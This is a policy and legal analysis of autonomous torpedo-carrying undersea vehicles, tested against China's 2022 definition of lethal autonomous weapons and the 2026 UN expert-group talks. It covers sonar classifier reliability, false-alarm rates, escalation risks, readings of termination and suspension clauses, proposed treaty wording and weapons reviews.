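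The navy would have to rely mainly on limits set before launch. It could restrict the torpedo's distance and depth and program it to shut down if it turned too far from the target's expected direction. A minimum running depth can protect surface ships from a torpedo meant for a submarine, but it can't protect a neutral submarine.

### The effect of all three limits together

Suppose the vehicle outside the strait carries two torpedoes, and at hour 48 of a ten-day patrol its permission to attack is extended by 12 hours. A ceasefire begins at hour 50, but jamming prevents any further messages from reaching the vehicle. It disarms at hour 60, 10 hours after the ceasefire began, and in that time it could have carried out at most two attacks in or near the box. If its permission had not expired, it would have stayed armed for the remaining 190 hours of the patrol after the ceasefire began.

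If 100 ships a day pass through the box, about 42 pass during those 10 hours, compared with about 790 in 190 hours. If the software has a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly attacking each one, the chance of at least one such attack is about 0.4% in the shorter period and 7.6% in the longer one. The chance is lower only because fewer ships are exposed to the weapon, and the risk to each ship that passes is still 1 in 10,000.

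Supporters of delegation can argue that such limits are enough when the target is predictable. SIPRI accepts that a user activating a weapon may sometimes reasonably assume that everything matching its target profile will be a military objective throughout the operation. Its examples include military naval vessels, which do not become civilian objects from one hour to the next. The argument is strong for an ambush of submarines where no friendly or neutral ones are present.

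But SIPRI also reports that the ICRC has serious doubts about using autonomous weapons lawfully over large areas or long periods. The assumption about naval vessels can also fail at sea, because a neutral navy's frigate is as military as an enemy's. If a neutral frigate with engines similar to an enemy's crossed the middle of the box at hour 55, the vehicle would be in the correct position, its permission would still be valid and it would have received no recall order. Whether it fired would depend on how well its software could tell the neutral frigate from an enemy one.

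## Target classes approved in advance

When a commander approves "enemy frigates" as targets, the vehicle receives a description that its software must later match to real ships. The description consists of stored sounds, a minimum score for a match, and perhaps conditions such as the target's speed or how long the match must last. The commander approves all of this, even if the written order says only "enemy frigates". Raising the minimum score makes the vehicle miss more enemy frigates but attack fewer other ships.

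### One ship, a group or an open class

The narrowest target description fits one ship, such as a frigate that a patrol aircraft tracked as it left port. A wider one fits a group that officers have identified, such as that frigate and two others sailing with it. The widest fits an open class, such as any frigate of that type in the strait, which on the UN chair's reading leaves the machine to select the target.

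When the target is one ship or a known group, officers can use the target's last known position, course and speed to rule out most other vessels. They cannot do this for an open class, because they have no particular ship in mind. The ships in the class can also change during a patrol. If one of the enemy's allies makes peace on the fifth day, its frigates stop being lawful targets but still sound the same.

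Sari uses existing Israeli weapons as models to compare two ways of matching a target to a description. The Harpy drone searches for radar signals and compares them with a library of hostile ones. The signal is the feature that defines the target, so matching it applies the operator's legal decision quite directly. A weapon modelled on the SPICE-250 guided bomb would instead classify objects by features it has learned to associate with a type of target. Its reliability depends on how well those features indicate the legally relevant ones.

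A vehicle that hunts frigates by sound is closer to the second design. A frigate is a lawful target because it belongs to an enemy navy, and its machinery noise is only indirect evidence of that. The LM2500, an American gas turbine, drives US destroyers and many other countries' frigates, and versions of it power some cruise ships.

Sari also warns that if a weapon adjusts its own target profiles or certainty thresholds, it is no longer clear whether the weapon is applying a legal description or rewriting it. China's Submarine Academy proposes self-updating software for tactical rules, which would raise this problem if the navy extended it to target recognition.

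### How passive sonar classifies a ship

Passive sonar detects sound without emitting any. A ship's engines, generators and pumps vibrate at steady rates and produce narrow tones, mostly at low frequencies. Its propeller can create bubbles that collapse noisily, in pulses as the blades turn. For example, a five-bladed propeller turning twice a second produces ten pulses a second. The flow of water around the ship adds a broad band of noise that changes with speed, according to *Mitigation of multi-path propagation artefacts in acoustic targets with adaptive cepstral filtering* (2025).

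Two older methods separate these sounds. LOFAR analysis plots the steady tones over time, and DEMON analysis extracts the pulses, from which an operator can estimate the propeller's speed and number of blades. The operator or a computer then compares the results with stored signatures. Most newer software turns the sound into a spectrogram, which shows how loud each frequency is over time, and uses a neural network trained on labelled examples to recognise patterns.

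Such a network usually gives only a label and a confidence score. *From Signals to Evidence* (2026) criticizes this output because it does not show which sounds support the label or how the surroundings affected those sounds. Investigators of a mistaken attack would want to know both.

The same ship can sound quite different from one day to the next. *Acoustic Classification of Maritime Vessels using Learnable Filterbanks* (2025) explains that wind and waves cover its tones, distance weakens some frequencies more than others, and movement shifts them slightly. Classifiers still lose ten percentage points or more of accuracy in tests where the distance or seabed depth changes. Many public recordings come from ships within 2 kilometres of the microphone. A sound that spread evenly in all directions would be 25 times weaker at 10 kilometres than at 2.

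Unfamiliar ships cause a different kind of error, because many classifiers can only assign ships to categories they were trained on. Such a classifier may label a new type of coastguard cutter a frigate because that is the closest category. A careful designer would add an "unknown" category and make the vehicle hold fire on any ship assigned to it.

Navies also imitate ships deliberately. The decoy in the Harbin trial sounded enough like a submarine to attract a torpedo, and an enemy could use similar decoys to make a vehicle waste its weapons. A warship could also broadcast the noise of a merchant ship to avoid attack. The other side might then accept looser matches between sounds and approved target classes, which would put real merchant ships at risk. *Waging warfare at sea* (Zeith, 2026) notes that naval forces rely on deception and concealment, and that the risk of mistaking civilians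 for military targets is high in crowded waters.

### Accuracy on unfamiliar ships and in new waters

Software can do well on a test without learning to recognize types of ship. If recordings of the same tug appear in both the training data and the test, it may recognize that particular tug. Hashemi, Stout and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *UniqueShip*, using Canadian recordings and funding from the US military agency DARPA. They trained software to sort sounds into tugs, tankers, cargo ships, passenger ships and background noise. They then compared a test in which ships could also appear in the training data with one in which every ship was new to the software.

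Three recent Chinese studies used DeepShip, an older collection of sounds from 265 ships in the same Canadian strait. Huang, Zhou and colleagues at Harbin Engineering University adapted a model built for human speech (*From Human Speech to Ocean Signals*, 2026). Feng, Ma and Zhu at the National University of Defense Technology designed a new kind of network (*Graph Embedding with Mel-spectrograms for Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition*, 2025). Cao, Zhang and Zhang at Northwestern Polytechnical University assembled 4,521 hours of further recordings and used some of them as extra training data (*ONCship*, 2026).

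| Study | Test recordings | Accuracy when test ships may also be in the training data | Accuracy when all test ships are new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashemi and colleagues | UniqueShip, 3,175 ships | 82.6% | 66.5% |
| Hashemi and colleagues | DeepShip | 71.0% | 58.8% |
| Huang and colleagues | DeepShip | 99.3% | Not reported |
| Feng and colleagues | DeepShip | 82.7% | Not reported |
| Cao and colleagues | DeepShip | Not reported | 69.4% |

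The 99.3% is therefore weak evidence of how the software would perform on a ship that was not in its training data. Another reason for caution is that Soti, Sone and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Deployable Underwater Vessel Classification*, could not reproduce the 95% accuracy reported for a published model on DeepShip. Their version reached 99% on its training data but only 62% on other recordings, although they had to guess some details of the original method.

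Huang and colleagues also tested their software, which was trained on Canadian recordings, on recordings from Spain. It correctly labelled 80.3% of five-second clips and 29 of 30 full recordings. This is encouraging for a vehicle that can follow a contact for several minutes, but the Spanish recordings were all of passenger ships. Software that always answered "passenger ship" would have scored 100%, and the test could not measure false alarms, which matter most for a weapon.

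Changing the recording equipment can also reduce accuracy. *Open-Set Vessel Re-Identification from Underwater Ship-Radiated Noise* (2026) examined software that judges whether two recordings come from the same ship. The software scored 0.857 on a mix of recordings from Spain and Brazil (0.5 is no better than chance), but about 0.30 of that score came from recognizing the site and equipment rather than the ships. A navy that built its signature library with seabed microphones would therefore need to test it again with the vehicle's own sonar.

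More training data helps, but slowly. Hashemi and colleagues found that doubling the number of ships in the data added about 2.5 percentage points, while doubling the hours of sound added only about one. If each doubling of ships kept adding 2.5 points, going from 66.5% to 99% would take 13 doublings, or about 26 million ships, far more than the world's merchant fleets contain. Better software could change this trend.

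None of these results comes from a Chinese weapon. Navies have secret recordings of warships and probably use much better sonar than a single microphone on the seabed. But warships are often quieter than merchant ships and try to avoid being recorded. Only about 1 in 290 labelled clips in Cao and colleagues' collection comes from a military vessel, and the collection has no category for submarines.

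### When most "target" calls are wrong

Even highly accurate software can be wrong about most of the ships it labels as targets if lawful targets are rare. Suppose 1 contact in 500 is a lawful target, and the software correctly labels 99% of targets and 99% of other ships. Out of 50,000 contacts, 100 are lawful targets, and the software labels 99 of them as targets. But it also labels 1% of the other 49,900 as targets, which is 499 ships. Only 99 of its 598 "target" labels are correct, or about 17%.

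Let *p* be the share of contacts that are lawful targets, *s* the share of those that the software recognizes, and *f* the share of other contacts that it wrongly calls targets. The share of "target" calls that are correct is then *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

If 100 ships pass through the strait each day, a vehicle on a ten-day patrol would label about 12 ships as targets and be wrong about 10 of them. A vehicle with two torpedoes would probably fire both within two days, and there is a 70% chance that neither would be aimed at a lawful target.

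Such a vehicle's 17% chance of being right would be very hard to defend under any of the standards of certainty that Sari collects from military manuals. Norway allows an attack only if the target is more likely than not to be lawful. France and Spain require "reasonable certainty", while Britain requires a possible civilian to be treated as one only when the doubt is substantial. Sari argues against any fixed threshold, because the certainty required depends on both the military advantage and the risk from a mistake.

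The result changes considerably if the target class is narrower or the area is quieter. Submarines should be easier to tell from merchant ships than frigates are. Suppose the software recognizes 99% of submarines and mistakes 1 surface ship in 1,000 for a submarine, but cannot tell whose submarine it is. The table assumes one neutral submarine for every ten enemy submarines in the busy strait, and no neutral submarines in the quiet area. Geofences could keep the vehicle in a quiet area.

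| Approved class and area | Share of contacts that are lawful targets | "Target" calls that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy frigates, busy strait | 1 in 500 | 17% |
| Enemy frigates, quiet area | 1 in 20 | 84% |
| Submarines, busy strait | 1 in 500 | 62% |
| Submarines, quiet area | 1 in 20 | 98% |

Better recognition of surface ships could not raise the figure for submarines in the busy strait above 91%, because the remaining errors would all involve neutral submarines.

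A designer could reduce false alarms by making the vehicle check every "target" call again. If the second check were also 99% accurate and its errors were independent of the first check's, about 95% of the remaining frigate calls in the busy strait would be correct. But the errors would often not be independent. A neutral frigate with the same engines as an enemy one would probably be misidentified on repeated checks too. A periscope camera would help more, since it provides a different kind of evidence, but the vehicle would have to come near the surface to use it.

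The software's confidence score can be misleading. The main collection that Hashemi and colleagues used has the same number of hours of data for each category, which is sensible for training but very different from a shipping lane. Software trained on such data may report 95% confidence that a ship is a frigate when that figure would be right only if frigates were as common as cargo ships. A commander needs to know how many "target" calls would be correct in a particular strait in a given week, and that depends on shipping traffic as well as on the software.

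### Ships that fit the description but not the law

A target class limited to submarines would exclude nearly all civilian vessels but not neutral submarines. Russia, China, India and Vietnam operate Kilo-class submarines, so recognizing the type does not show which navy owns the boat. A navy can keep its own submarines away from the armed vehicles by assigning them separate areas, as navies already do to prevent collisions and accidental attacks. It cannot assign areas to neutral submarines, and their navies keep their positions secret. If the vehicle used a sound signal to request identification, it would reveal itself, and a neutral captain would have little reason to answer.

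Merchant ships carrying arms raise the opposite difficulty, because a lawful target may sound entirely civilian. An enemy cargo ship taking missiles to the front may be a military objective, but the missiles make no noise for the vehicle to detect. If the approved class includes that type of ship, the vehicle may also sink an identical one carrying grain.

The navy could instead order an attack on that one cargo ship, but the vehicle would then have to recognize it. Cao and colleagues tested this with ten-second clips of 50 ships, recorded at least six hours apart. Their software identified the right ship 53% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing, and the right ship was among its top five answers almost 70% of the time. The test included only those 50 ships, whereas nearly all the ships at sea would be new to the software. The navy would also need to know that the missiles were still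 aboard.

Sonar may not be able to tell a warship that has surrendered from one that has lost its engines but keeps fighting. Only the second is a lawful target. A navy could forbid attacks on ships whose propellers have stopped, which would protect many surrendering crews but also spare an enemy frigate that drifts quietly to listen for submarines. The rule is easier to write for submarines, which generally surrender by surfacing. A vehicle restricted to submerged targets, as CAPTOR was, will leave most surrendering submarines alone.

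The ICRC proposes banning weapons that target people partly because they endanger wounded, sick and surrendering combatants, but sailors trying to surrender aboard a warship face much the same danger.

A successful attack may leave hundreds of people in the water. The Second Geneva Convention requires both sides to take all possible measures after each engagement to search for and collect survivors. An uncrewed vehicle cannot take anyone aboard, and crewed submarines rarely have room either. The vehicle could at least report the survivors' position, if its navy accepted the risk of discovery.

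The vehicle might also attack a ship that comes to help. In September 1914 a German submarine torpedoed the British cruiser *Aboukir* and then two more cruisers that had stopped to rescue its crew, killing more than 1,400 men in all. A rescuing warship is not automatically immune from attack. A captain can still choose to spare it, but the vehicle's software would attack it if it matched an approved target class. A commander could prevent this by having the vehicle lock its torpedoes for several hours after each attack.

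### Escalation after a mistaken attack

A submarine that carries nuclear missiles is a lawful military objective in war. The vehicle could therefore sink one without violating the rule of distinction and still cause a nuclear crisis. Nuclear powers rely on these submarines to survive a surprise attack and strike back. If one sinks, its government may suspect that the enemy is trying to destroy its nuclear forces, and may feel pressure to use the remaining weapons before losing them too.

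The vehicle might easily mistake a nuclear-armed submarine for a conventionally armed one. The US Navy built 18 Ohio-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles and later converted four of them to carry conventional cruise missiles. China would have good reason to attack those four in a war over Taiwan, but they would probably sound very much like the nuclear-armed ones.

Excluding missile submarines from the class helps only if the software can recognize them. Navies make them very quiet, so the signature library may contain few good recordings or none. It would be safer to keep the vehicle in waters where a missile submarine has little reason to go, such as a shallow strait. Choosing those waters still involves some guesswork, because nuclear powers keep their patrol areas secret.

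After the attack, the attacking government may know only that a torpedo hit a submarine. The other government may notice nothing until its submarine, which seldom transmits, fails to report. Leaders might use the delay to find out more or to prepare for the worst. If the attacker blamed a software error, the other government would have little reason to believe it.

Software doesn't understand the stakes as a captain does, so it applies the same threshold to every submarine unless planners have set a stricter one for certain cases. Vehicles that share a signature library also share its errors, so several could attack missile submarines by mistake in the same week, which would look much like a deliberate campaign to the other side.

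A mistaken attack on an ordinary ship can also be dangerous. Sinking one frigate during a crisis between two countries might start a war, and sinking a neutral country's frigate during a war might bring that country into it.

### Warships as military objectives by nature

The sea is a more favourable place for autonomous weapons than a city. A frigate usually carries few civilians and, unlike a requisitioned ferry, does not return to civilian use during a patrol. The ICRC would limit autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, among which it includes warships.

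But the phrase "by nature" refers only to the type of object a ship is. A commander also has to consider whose ship it is, whether it has surrendered and what is near it.

Proportionality is harder to settle in advance. Sari argues that nobody can assess it until a specific target has been chosen, and with an open class, the weapon selects the target after activation. The navy could have a person use the weapon's sensor data to assess the expected harm, but this requires time and a working link. It could leave the assessment to the software, though nearly everyone agrees that current AI cannot make such judgments. Or it could program the weapon to withdraw whenever an attack might harm civilians, which Sari thinks would severely limit the weapon's usefulness.

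Withdrawal should work better at sea than on land, because there are no houses around a frigate in open water. A vehicle could hold fire whenever it detected another vessel within, say, 3 kilometres of the target. To do so, it would have to hear the second vessel over the frigate's noise. Hashemi and colleagues left out recordings with two or more ships close to the microphone, so their accuracy figures do not cover this case. Even if the rule protected a nearby tanker, it might not protect people in a sailing yacht or a lifeboat, which may make almost no sound.

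## Four undersea missions tested against China's definition

This section applies China's two tests to four hypothetical missions. No public evidence shows that the Chinese navy has ordered any of them. In each, a commander signs the orders before the vehicle leaves the pier.

- The minelayer travels for 30 hours, lays six anchored contact mines at planned coordinates and returns, with no contact on the way. The mines explode when any ship touches them and make themselves harmless after 60 days.
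- The silent hunter carries two torpedoes and has no receiver. It searches a box of open sea for one class of submarine and attacks any that it finds. After 72 hours it locks its torpedoes and goes home.
- The hunter with check-ins has the same orders but comes up every 12 hours. An officer can then recall it or extend its permission to fire, which otherwise lapses.
- The learning hunter has the silent hunter's orders and no receiver either, but its software keeps changing at sea.

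### The five characteristics, mission by mission

All four missions meet China's criterion of lethality, because a mine or a torpedo can sink a crewed vessel.

Nobody intervenes while the minelayer, the silent hunter or the learning hunter is at sea, so all three are autonomous if the task starts at launch. The hunter with check-ins is in contact every 12 hours during its 72-hour mission, five times in all. If each contact lasts 10 minutes, the total is 50 minutes, or about 1% of the mission. Even this takes the vehicle out of the category, because China requires human intervention to be absent during the "entire process". It is also the only one of the four that an officer can stop, either by recalling it or by letting its permission lapse.

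The hunters are designed to attack only one class of submarine, so they do not kill regardless of target, even if their software sometimes misidentifies what it detects. The contact mines do kill regardless of target, since any ship can set them off.

Only the learning hunter could meet the definition's evolution criterion, and only if its capabilities grow beyond human expectations. If it recognizes submarines slightly better after two days, as its engineers intended, that might not count. It would more likely count if it also taught itself, without anyone having planned it, to imitate a merchant ship's noise so that submarines let it come close.

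The table applies the readings least favourable to the weapons, so neither programming before launch nor a timer counts as human control.

| Mission | Lethal | Autonomous | No way to terminate | Indiscriminate | Evolving | China's proposed ban | China's acceptable test | UN characterization, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minelayer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mines yes, vehicle no | No | Not covered | Fails, if it applies | Probably not covered |
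| Silent hunter | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Not covered | Fails | Covered |
| Hunter with check-ins | Yes | No | No | No | No | Not covered | Fails read literally | Covered |
| Learning hunter | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Not covered | Fails | Covered |

The minelayer and the learning hunter each have four of the five characteristics, so the ban covers neither. The minelayer is exempt because its mines do not learn, and the learning hunter because it has a target filter.

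China would probably object to the minelayer's place in the table. In its 2022 paper, China treats autonomy outside the kill chain as harmless, and the vehicle only steers to a set of coordinates. According to a United Nations transcript, China told the UN expert group on 1 September 2026 that weapons which "can be activated passively" have existed since the First World War. It warned against wording that would bring "a large number of non-autonomous weapons" into the definition. China did not name mines, but they fit the description.

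The UN characterization probably leaves out the minelayer for a similar reason, since a contact mine does not identify or select anything. It would probably cover a mine that listens for submarines and releases a torpedo. It would also cover the minelaying vehicle if it could carry torpedoes and had the software to use them, because paragraph 25 depends on what a weapon can do.

The UN talks also dealt with learning separately from the definition. The draft under discussion on 1 September required a human to carry out or authorize any substantial change to a weapon's target or mission parameters. Italy supported this as a limit on systems that teach themselves after activation and might then rewrite what people had entered. Two days later the chair replaced "substantially" with "material", which he considered clearer. Turkey's statement on the final day, about mission parameters in paragraph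 36(d), suggests that the text still contained a version of the rule. The learning hunter could break such a rule without meeting China's criterion of evolution, for example if it widened its search to a second class of submarine and its engineers had thought that change possible.

### Programming before launch and the "entire process"

China's paper gives a good reason not to count writing the target list as human intervention, a reading under which none of the four vehicles would be autonomous. In paragraph 7, China describes the purpose of autonomy as helping weapons to accomplish missions "assigned by human beings". China therefore assumes that a weapon can be autonomous even when people give it orders. Paragraph 11 also refers to "executing a task", which most naturally begins after someone has assigned it.

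The word "control" is harder to apply, because China's definition counts a weapon as autonomous only if it lacks both intervention and control, and the geofence that a planner drew at the pier still works on the third day. The United States argued on 1 September that weapons have contained automated measures of control for decades, and that these give effect to human judgments. On that view, the silent hunter is under control throughout its voyage, although nobody can reach it. But almost every weapon has some programmed limit, so hardly any would count as autonomous, and the ban would cover almost nothing.

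It makes more sense to count only what people can do after launch. The word "entire" is still a problem, because one routine message at hour 12 makes all of a 72-hour mission non-autonomous. China could avoid this by treating each attack as a separate task.

### Timers as a way to terminate

The silent hunter locks its torpedoes after 72 hours. China's termination clause requires only that there be "no way to terminate the operation", without specifying who or what would terminate it. In paragraph 13, China requires that acceptable weapons can be suspended "by human beings". A lawyer defending the silent hunter would argue that China deliberately left humans out of the termination clause, so the automatic lock counts as a way to terminate the operation.

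But the 72-hour timer only ends the mission on schedule, which is different from terminating it. A torpedo also stops when its fuel runs out, and a vehicle stops when its battery is flat. If such endings counted as termination, no weapon would be impossible to terminate, and China would have had no reason to list that characteristic.

A rule that ends the mission early for a specific reason, such as too much uncertainty about the vehicle's position, has a better claim because it can stop an attack that would otherwise go ahead. But it responds only to problems the planners foresaw, so neither design would respond to a ceasefire at hour 20.

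Other governments have been willing to accept automatic stops. Italy described the draft's deactivation measure as including both automatic and manual systems. India went further and told the group that timely deactivation may not always be possible, because it depends on the weapon's design. India also wanted the text to allow for redirecting a weapon to another target or purpose, but a vehicle without a receiver could not be redirected either.

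### Suspension "at any time"

If "at any time" is read literally, the hunter with check-ins fails China's test for an acceptable weapon, because nobody can suspend it between check-ins. It passes on a looser reading, in which an officer may decide to suspend the vehicle at any time and the order takes effect at the next check-in. People often use the phrase this way, as when a bank lets customers cancel a service at any time but closes the account at the end of the month.

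This reading sets no maximum delay, so a vehicle that checked in every 30 days would pass as easily as one that checked in every hour. It also does not fit the purpose of suspending a weapon, which is to prevent an attack that has become wrong since the commander approved it.

The definition would be more useful if it were read as a test of whether people have a chance to intervene before each attack. The hunter would pass if it found a submarine, followed it quietly, came up for instructions and fired only if nobody objected. It would pass even after ten hours out of contact, because it could not attack during those hours. This reading departs from China's wording but keeps the protection the wording seems meant to give. The hunter with check-ins also fails this test, because it can fire at hour 5 without giving people a chance to intervene.

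The three ambiguities together change how many of the five characteristics each mission has:

| Reading | Minelayer | Silent hunter | Hunter with check-ins | Learning hunter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task is a single attack, and only human action after launch counts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| The task is the whole voyage, and only human action after launch counts | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| As above, but a timer counts as termination | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
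| As above, but programming also counts as intervention | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

No reading gives any mission all five, so the argument over these words matters much less for the ban than for the acceptable test.

### How a target filter defeats the ban

The three hunters fall outside the ban on every reading because they lack the fourth characteristic, indiscriminate killing. Even an unreliable target filter seems to be enough to exempt a weapon, because China's wording covers only killing "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".

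A geofence seems to have the same effect, since a vehicle that attacks only inside a set area makes its attacks depend on at least one condition. This result is hard to accept, because a vehicle that sank everything inside a box 40 kilometres wide would be indiscriminate in any ordinary sense. If a boundary were enough, even a contact mine would fall outside the clause, because its anchor keeps it in one place. The argument based on a target filter is much stronger, because it follows from the clause's plain wording.

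Oddly, the learning hunter would fall under the ban only if the navy removed the one feature that makes it useful, its ability to find submarines and leave other vessels alone. A government that built a banned weapon could take it outside the ban by adding a trivial filter, such as a rule against attacking anything shorter than 10 metres.

China could avoid this by giving "indiscriminate" its legal meaning. Under Additional Protocol I, an attack is also indiscriminate if it uses a weapon that people cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires. On 1 September, the European Union supported a similar prohibition. Under this meaning, the learning hunter might have all five characteristics if nobody could predict what it would attack by the third day. The silent hunter would still fall outside China's definition because its software does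 not evolve.

### Oversight, intention or drafting

The three hunters also fail China's test for acceptable weapons, so they fit neither of its two categories. China may have overlooked this gap. The 2022 paper never mentions ships, submarines or the loss of communications, and its only example of a weapon platform is a drone. China also asked for more specific criteria only on autonomy and evolution, which suggests it considered termination and indiscriminate killing already clear.

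An oversight is a weaker explanation for the years since. Researchers at the navy's Submarine Academy wrote in 2023 that people have very limited control over a torpedo launch from an uncrewed vehicle. Mako, writing for the Lieber Institute in March 2026, found no new Chinese working papers in the expert group and no change in rhetoric. Chinese diplomats may not have read the torpedo research, but they have had four years to hear the criticism of their definition.

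Mako thinks the narrow threshold is useful to China because it leaves room for the military's AI plans. The paper supports his view of the ban, since China warns in it that general prohibitions could weaken countries' defences.

China's intervention on 1 September 2026 is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Under the draft, a weapon fell outside the UN characterization if officers had determined its specific target. Brazil wanted them to have determined the circumstances of the attack too, and the chair's version referred to "the moment of engagement". China did not want the moment to be a precondition, and suggested either saying that it "may also be taken into account" or deleting the words. Without the extra condition, it would be easier to argue that a vehicle with 90 days to find one named frigate was outside the characterization. But Israel also wanted the words deleted, and Japan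 and Greece doubted that anyone could determine the moment in advance. China's objection was therefore fairly ordinary, and its example of passively activated weapons was reasonable.

China's strict test for "acceptable" weapons is the best evidence against the idea that it wrote its definition to protect undersea vehicles. A drafter thinking of submarines would probably not have written "at any time". China could have made an exception where deactivation was not technically feasible, as France and Germany had suggested, or spoken openly about weapons that people cannot always stop, as India later did, but it used no such wording.

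The paper also shows signs of hurried or imprecise drafting. In paragraph 10, China proposes "classifying autonomous weapons systems into two categories", which implies that every such weapon belongs in one or the other, but the two definitions describe opposite extremes and do not cover weapons in between. The same paragraph begins with "Parities" instead of "Parties", and the list of characteristics opens with the ungrammatical "should include but not limited to". The UN issued the paper only in English, so there is no official Chinese version that could settle its meaning.

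The evidence suggests that China deliberately made the ban narrow, following the model of the blinding-laser protocol, and that the gap between the categories was probably a drafting accident. Leaving the gap open since then has not hurt China, which may be why nobody has closed it.

### Control across the life cycle

China's defenders could fairly say that this treats a 2022 working paper like a finished treaty. China wrote that its classification would not hamper further discussion of the definition, and it invited states to make some of the criteria more specific. It also proposed tiered rules that take account of a weapon's characteristics and the "complex and open environment". One of those tiers could be a national rule for weapons that lose contact under water, limiting them to short missions and narrow target classes and requiring frequent check-ins.

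The strongest part of this defence is that people can control a weapon throughout its life. In paragraph 15, China asks for human-machine interaction "throughout the life cycle". Many governments that want stricter rules than China also use this idea. The European Union told the expert group that human judgment and control must cover the whole life cycle. France said commanders can exercise control during development as well as deployment.

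Czechia gave the fullest account of how this works. In its view, people exercise judgment when they review a weapon's legality, test it, define its purpose, and set its permitted target profile, limits on area and time, and conditions for activation and termination. Czechia concluded that judgment need not come immediately before each engagement. It added that a machine may classify objects, but people must make the legal assessment.

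By this standard, the silent hunter might be under good control if engineers had tested its software for three years, lawyers had limited it to one class of submarine, and a commander had chosen an area that neutral submarines never enter. An operator watching a screen with poor data might then add very little control. Even the campaign group Stop Killer Robots told the meeting that human control does not mean constant direct control.

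Several states accepted that point but still objected to relying on a single decision before launch. Switzerland said a prior assessment alone is not sufficient, and Austria rejected any wording implying that a "one-off" authorization would be enough. In the debate on 31 August, Ireland argued that an operator's assessment of a target degrades the longer and farther a weapon operates. The next day it proposed requiring people to "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment throughout the operation".

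The silent hunter would not meet Ireland's wording, since nobody has such a capacity after launch. The hunter with check-ins is a borderline case. Ireland said it was not asking for constant direct control, so a capacity that returned every 12 hours might be enough. Germany liked most of the proposal but wanted to remove the words "throughout the operation of the system", because they could imply constant oversight. Without those words, a navy could argue that it gave effect to its judgment when it programmed the geofence.

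The life-cycle argument does not help the silent hunter pass China's own test either, because China lists suspension by human beings as a separate condition from reliability and compliance with the laws of war. Three years of testing can make a vehicle more reliable, but they do not let anyone stop it 20 hours into a mission. The argument is stronger for the hunter with check-ins, because thorough preparation would make a 12-hour gap in contact less dangerous.

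### Wording that would close the gap

Replacing "all of the five characteristics" with "any of" them would go much too far, because lethality alone would then be enough and the treaty would ban every rifle. Adding "by human beings" to the termination clause would settle the argument about timers, but the hunters would still escape through their target filters. A better approach is to turn China's acceptable test into a binding minimum:

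1. States may not use a weapon that selects its own targets unless humans can suspend it and it can comply with the laws of war on the planned mission.
2. Limits that people program before launch, including timers, do not count as a way for humans to suspend the weapon.
3. If the weapon will be out of contact, its permission to attack must lapse after a stated number of hours unless a human renews it.
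4. The weapon may not widen its own target class or limits without a human's approval.

The first clause relies on target selection because that separates these weapons from others. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Sari calls the capacity to select a target without human intervention the core of the definition. An ordinary homing torpedo would therefore stay legal if a captain had chosen the target ship. Contact mines would remain under the older law of mines.

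The silent hunter and the learning hunter would fail, because no human can suspend them. The hunter with check-ins would pass if the stated period were 12 hours or longer. But if the period were 72 hours, a navy could fit a receiver to the silent hunter, leave the receiver unused for the whole mission and claim to have complied.

This wording would probably ban mines that wait for months and then release a torpedo at a submarine, unless their owner could switch them off by a coded signal. Navies that own such mines would ask for an exception. They would also object that an enemy could disarm their vehicles by jamming the renewals, which would be a serious risk in a major war.

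The ICRC (2026) would keep the UN characterization as the foundation for all later provisions, and these clauses could be added to it without changing paragraph 25. Løvold reports that the expert group's new mandate is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", so any state could block the clauses. China could still publish the same rules as national policy without waiting for other states, and its 2022 paper already contains most of the first clause.

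### National weapons reviews

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. China is a party, so it must review an armed undersea vehicle before the navy puts it into service. The duty also covers methods of warfare, so a plan to send vehicles out with permission to fire and no means of recall may need a review even if their hulls and torpedoes are old.

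For the silent hunter, reviewers would need to know how often the software mistakes other vessels for the approved submarine, and in which waters. They would also need evidence about the vehicle's position error, its behaviour when a sensor fails and the reliability of the switch that locks its torpedoes. They could then approve it with conditions, such as use only in deep water with no neutral submarines nearby. The commander would still have to judge each mission, because the reviewers might finish two years before a war and know nothing about the traffic in the box.

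Software makes it hard to say when a review is complete. If the navy replaces the sound library, the vehicle may attack different ships even though its exterior is unchanged. A careful government would review any update that affects targeting. The learning hunter's software changes during the mission, so the version that fires on the third day differs slightly from the one lawyers approved at the pier. Reviewers would have to establish how far it could change, and they would have good grounds to refuse approval if they could not.

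Article 36 does not require a government to publish or even announce its reviews. China, like other major powers, reveals very little about its own, and Mako points out that compliance checks depend mainly on states assessing themselves. Outside oversight is limited to bodies such as the ICRC, UN fact-finding missions and the International Criminal Court, of which China is not a member. A court or fact-finding mission would also normally act after an attack.

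China could partly answer its own 2016 objections to national reviews by publishing how it reviews undersea vehicles. It could describe the procedure, the kinds of tests and who makes the final decision without revealing any sonar recordings.

### Checking a vehicle from outside

The silent hunter, the hunter with check-ins and the learning hunter could all be the same vehicle. The period after which permission lapses may be one number in a mission file, which a technician could change from 12 hours to 720 on the morning of departure. Satellite images may show torpedo doors, which suggest that a vehicle is lethal, but they show nothing about the other four characteristics.

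An antenna would be slightly better evidence, since a vehicle without one could hardly receive a recall by radio, but it would not prove that the software acts on recall orders. A foreign navy that tracked a vehicle for a month might notice that it came up every 12 hours. The navy still could not tell whether a missed check-in locked the torpedoes unless it jammed a check-in and waited to see whether the vehicle attacked something.

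Inspectors with access to the software would learn much more, but no navy is likely to show a rival how its weapons recognize submarines. Turkey asked the expert group to record that nothing in its report requires states to share source code or training data, and most countries with advanced weapons would probably agree.

A digital fingerprint could help investigators after an incident. Before each mission, the navy would calculate a short code from the files containing the vehicle's software and orders, and deposit it with a neutral body. Nobody could reconstruct the files from the code, but changing even one character in the files would produce a different code. If the vehicle later sank a neutral country's submarine, the navy could hand over the files in confidence. Investigators could check that they matched the deposited code, then see which target class the commander had approved and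 when that approval was due to expire.

The fingerprint would not prove that the vehicle had run those files. Investigators would need a secure record from the vehicle to show that, and the vehicle might be on the seabed. The navy would also have to agree to open the files after an attack that embarrassed it, and no public Chinese source proposes such an arrangement.
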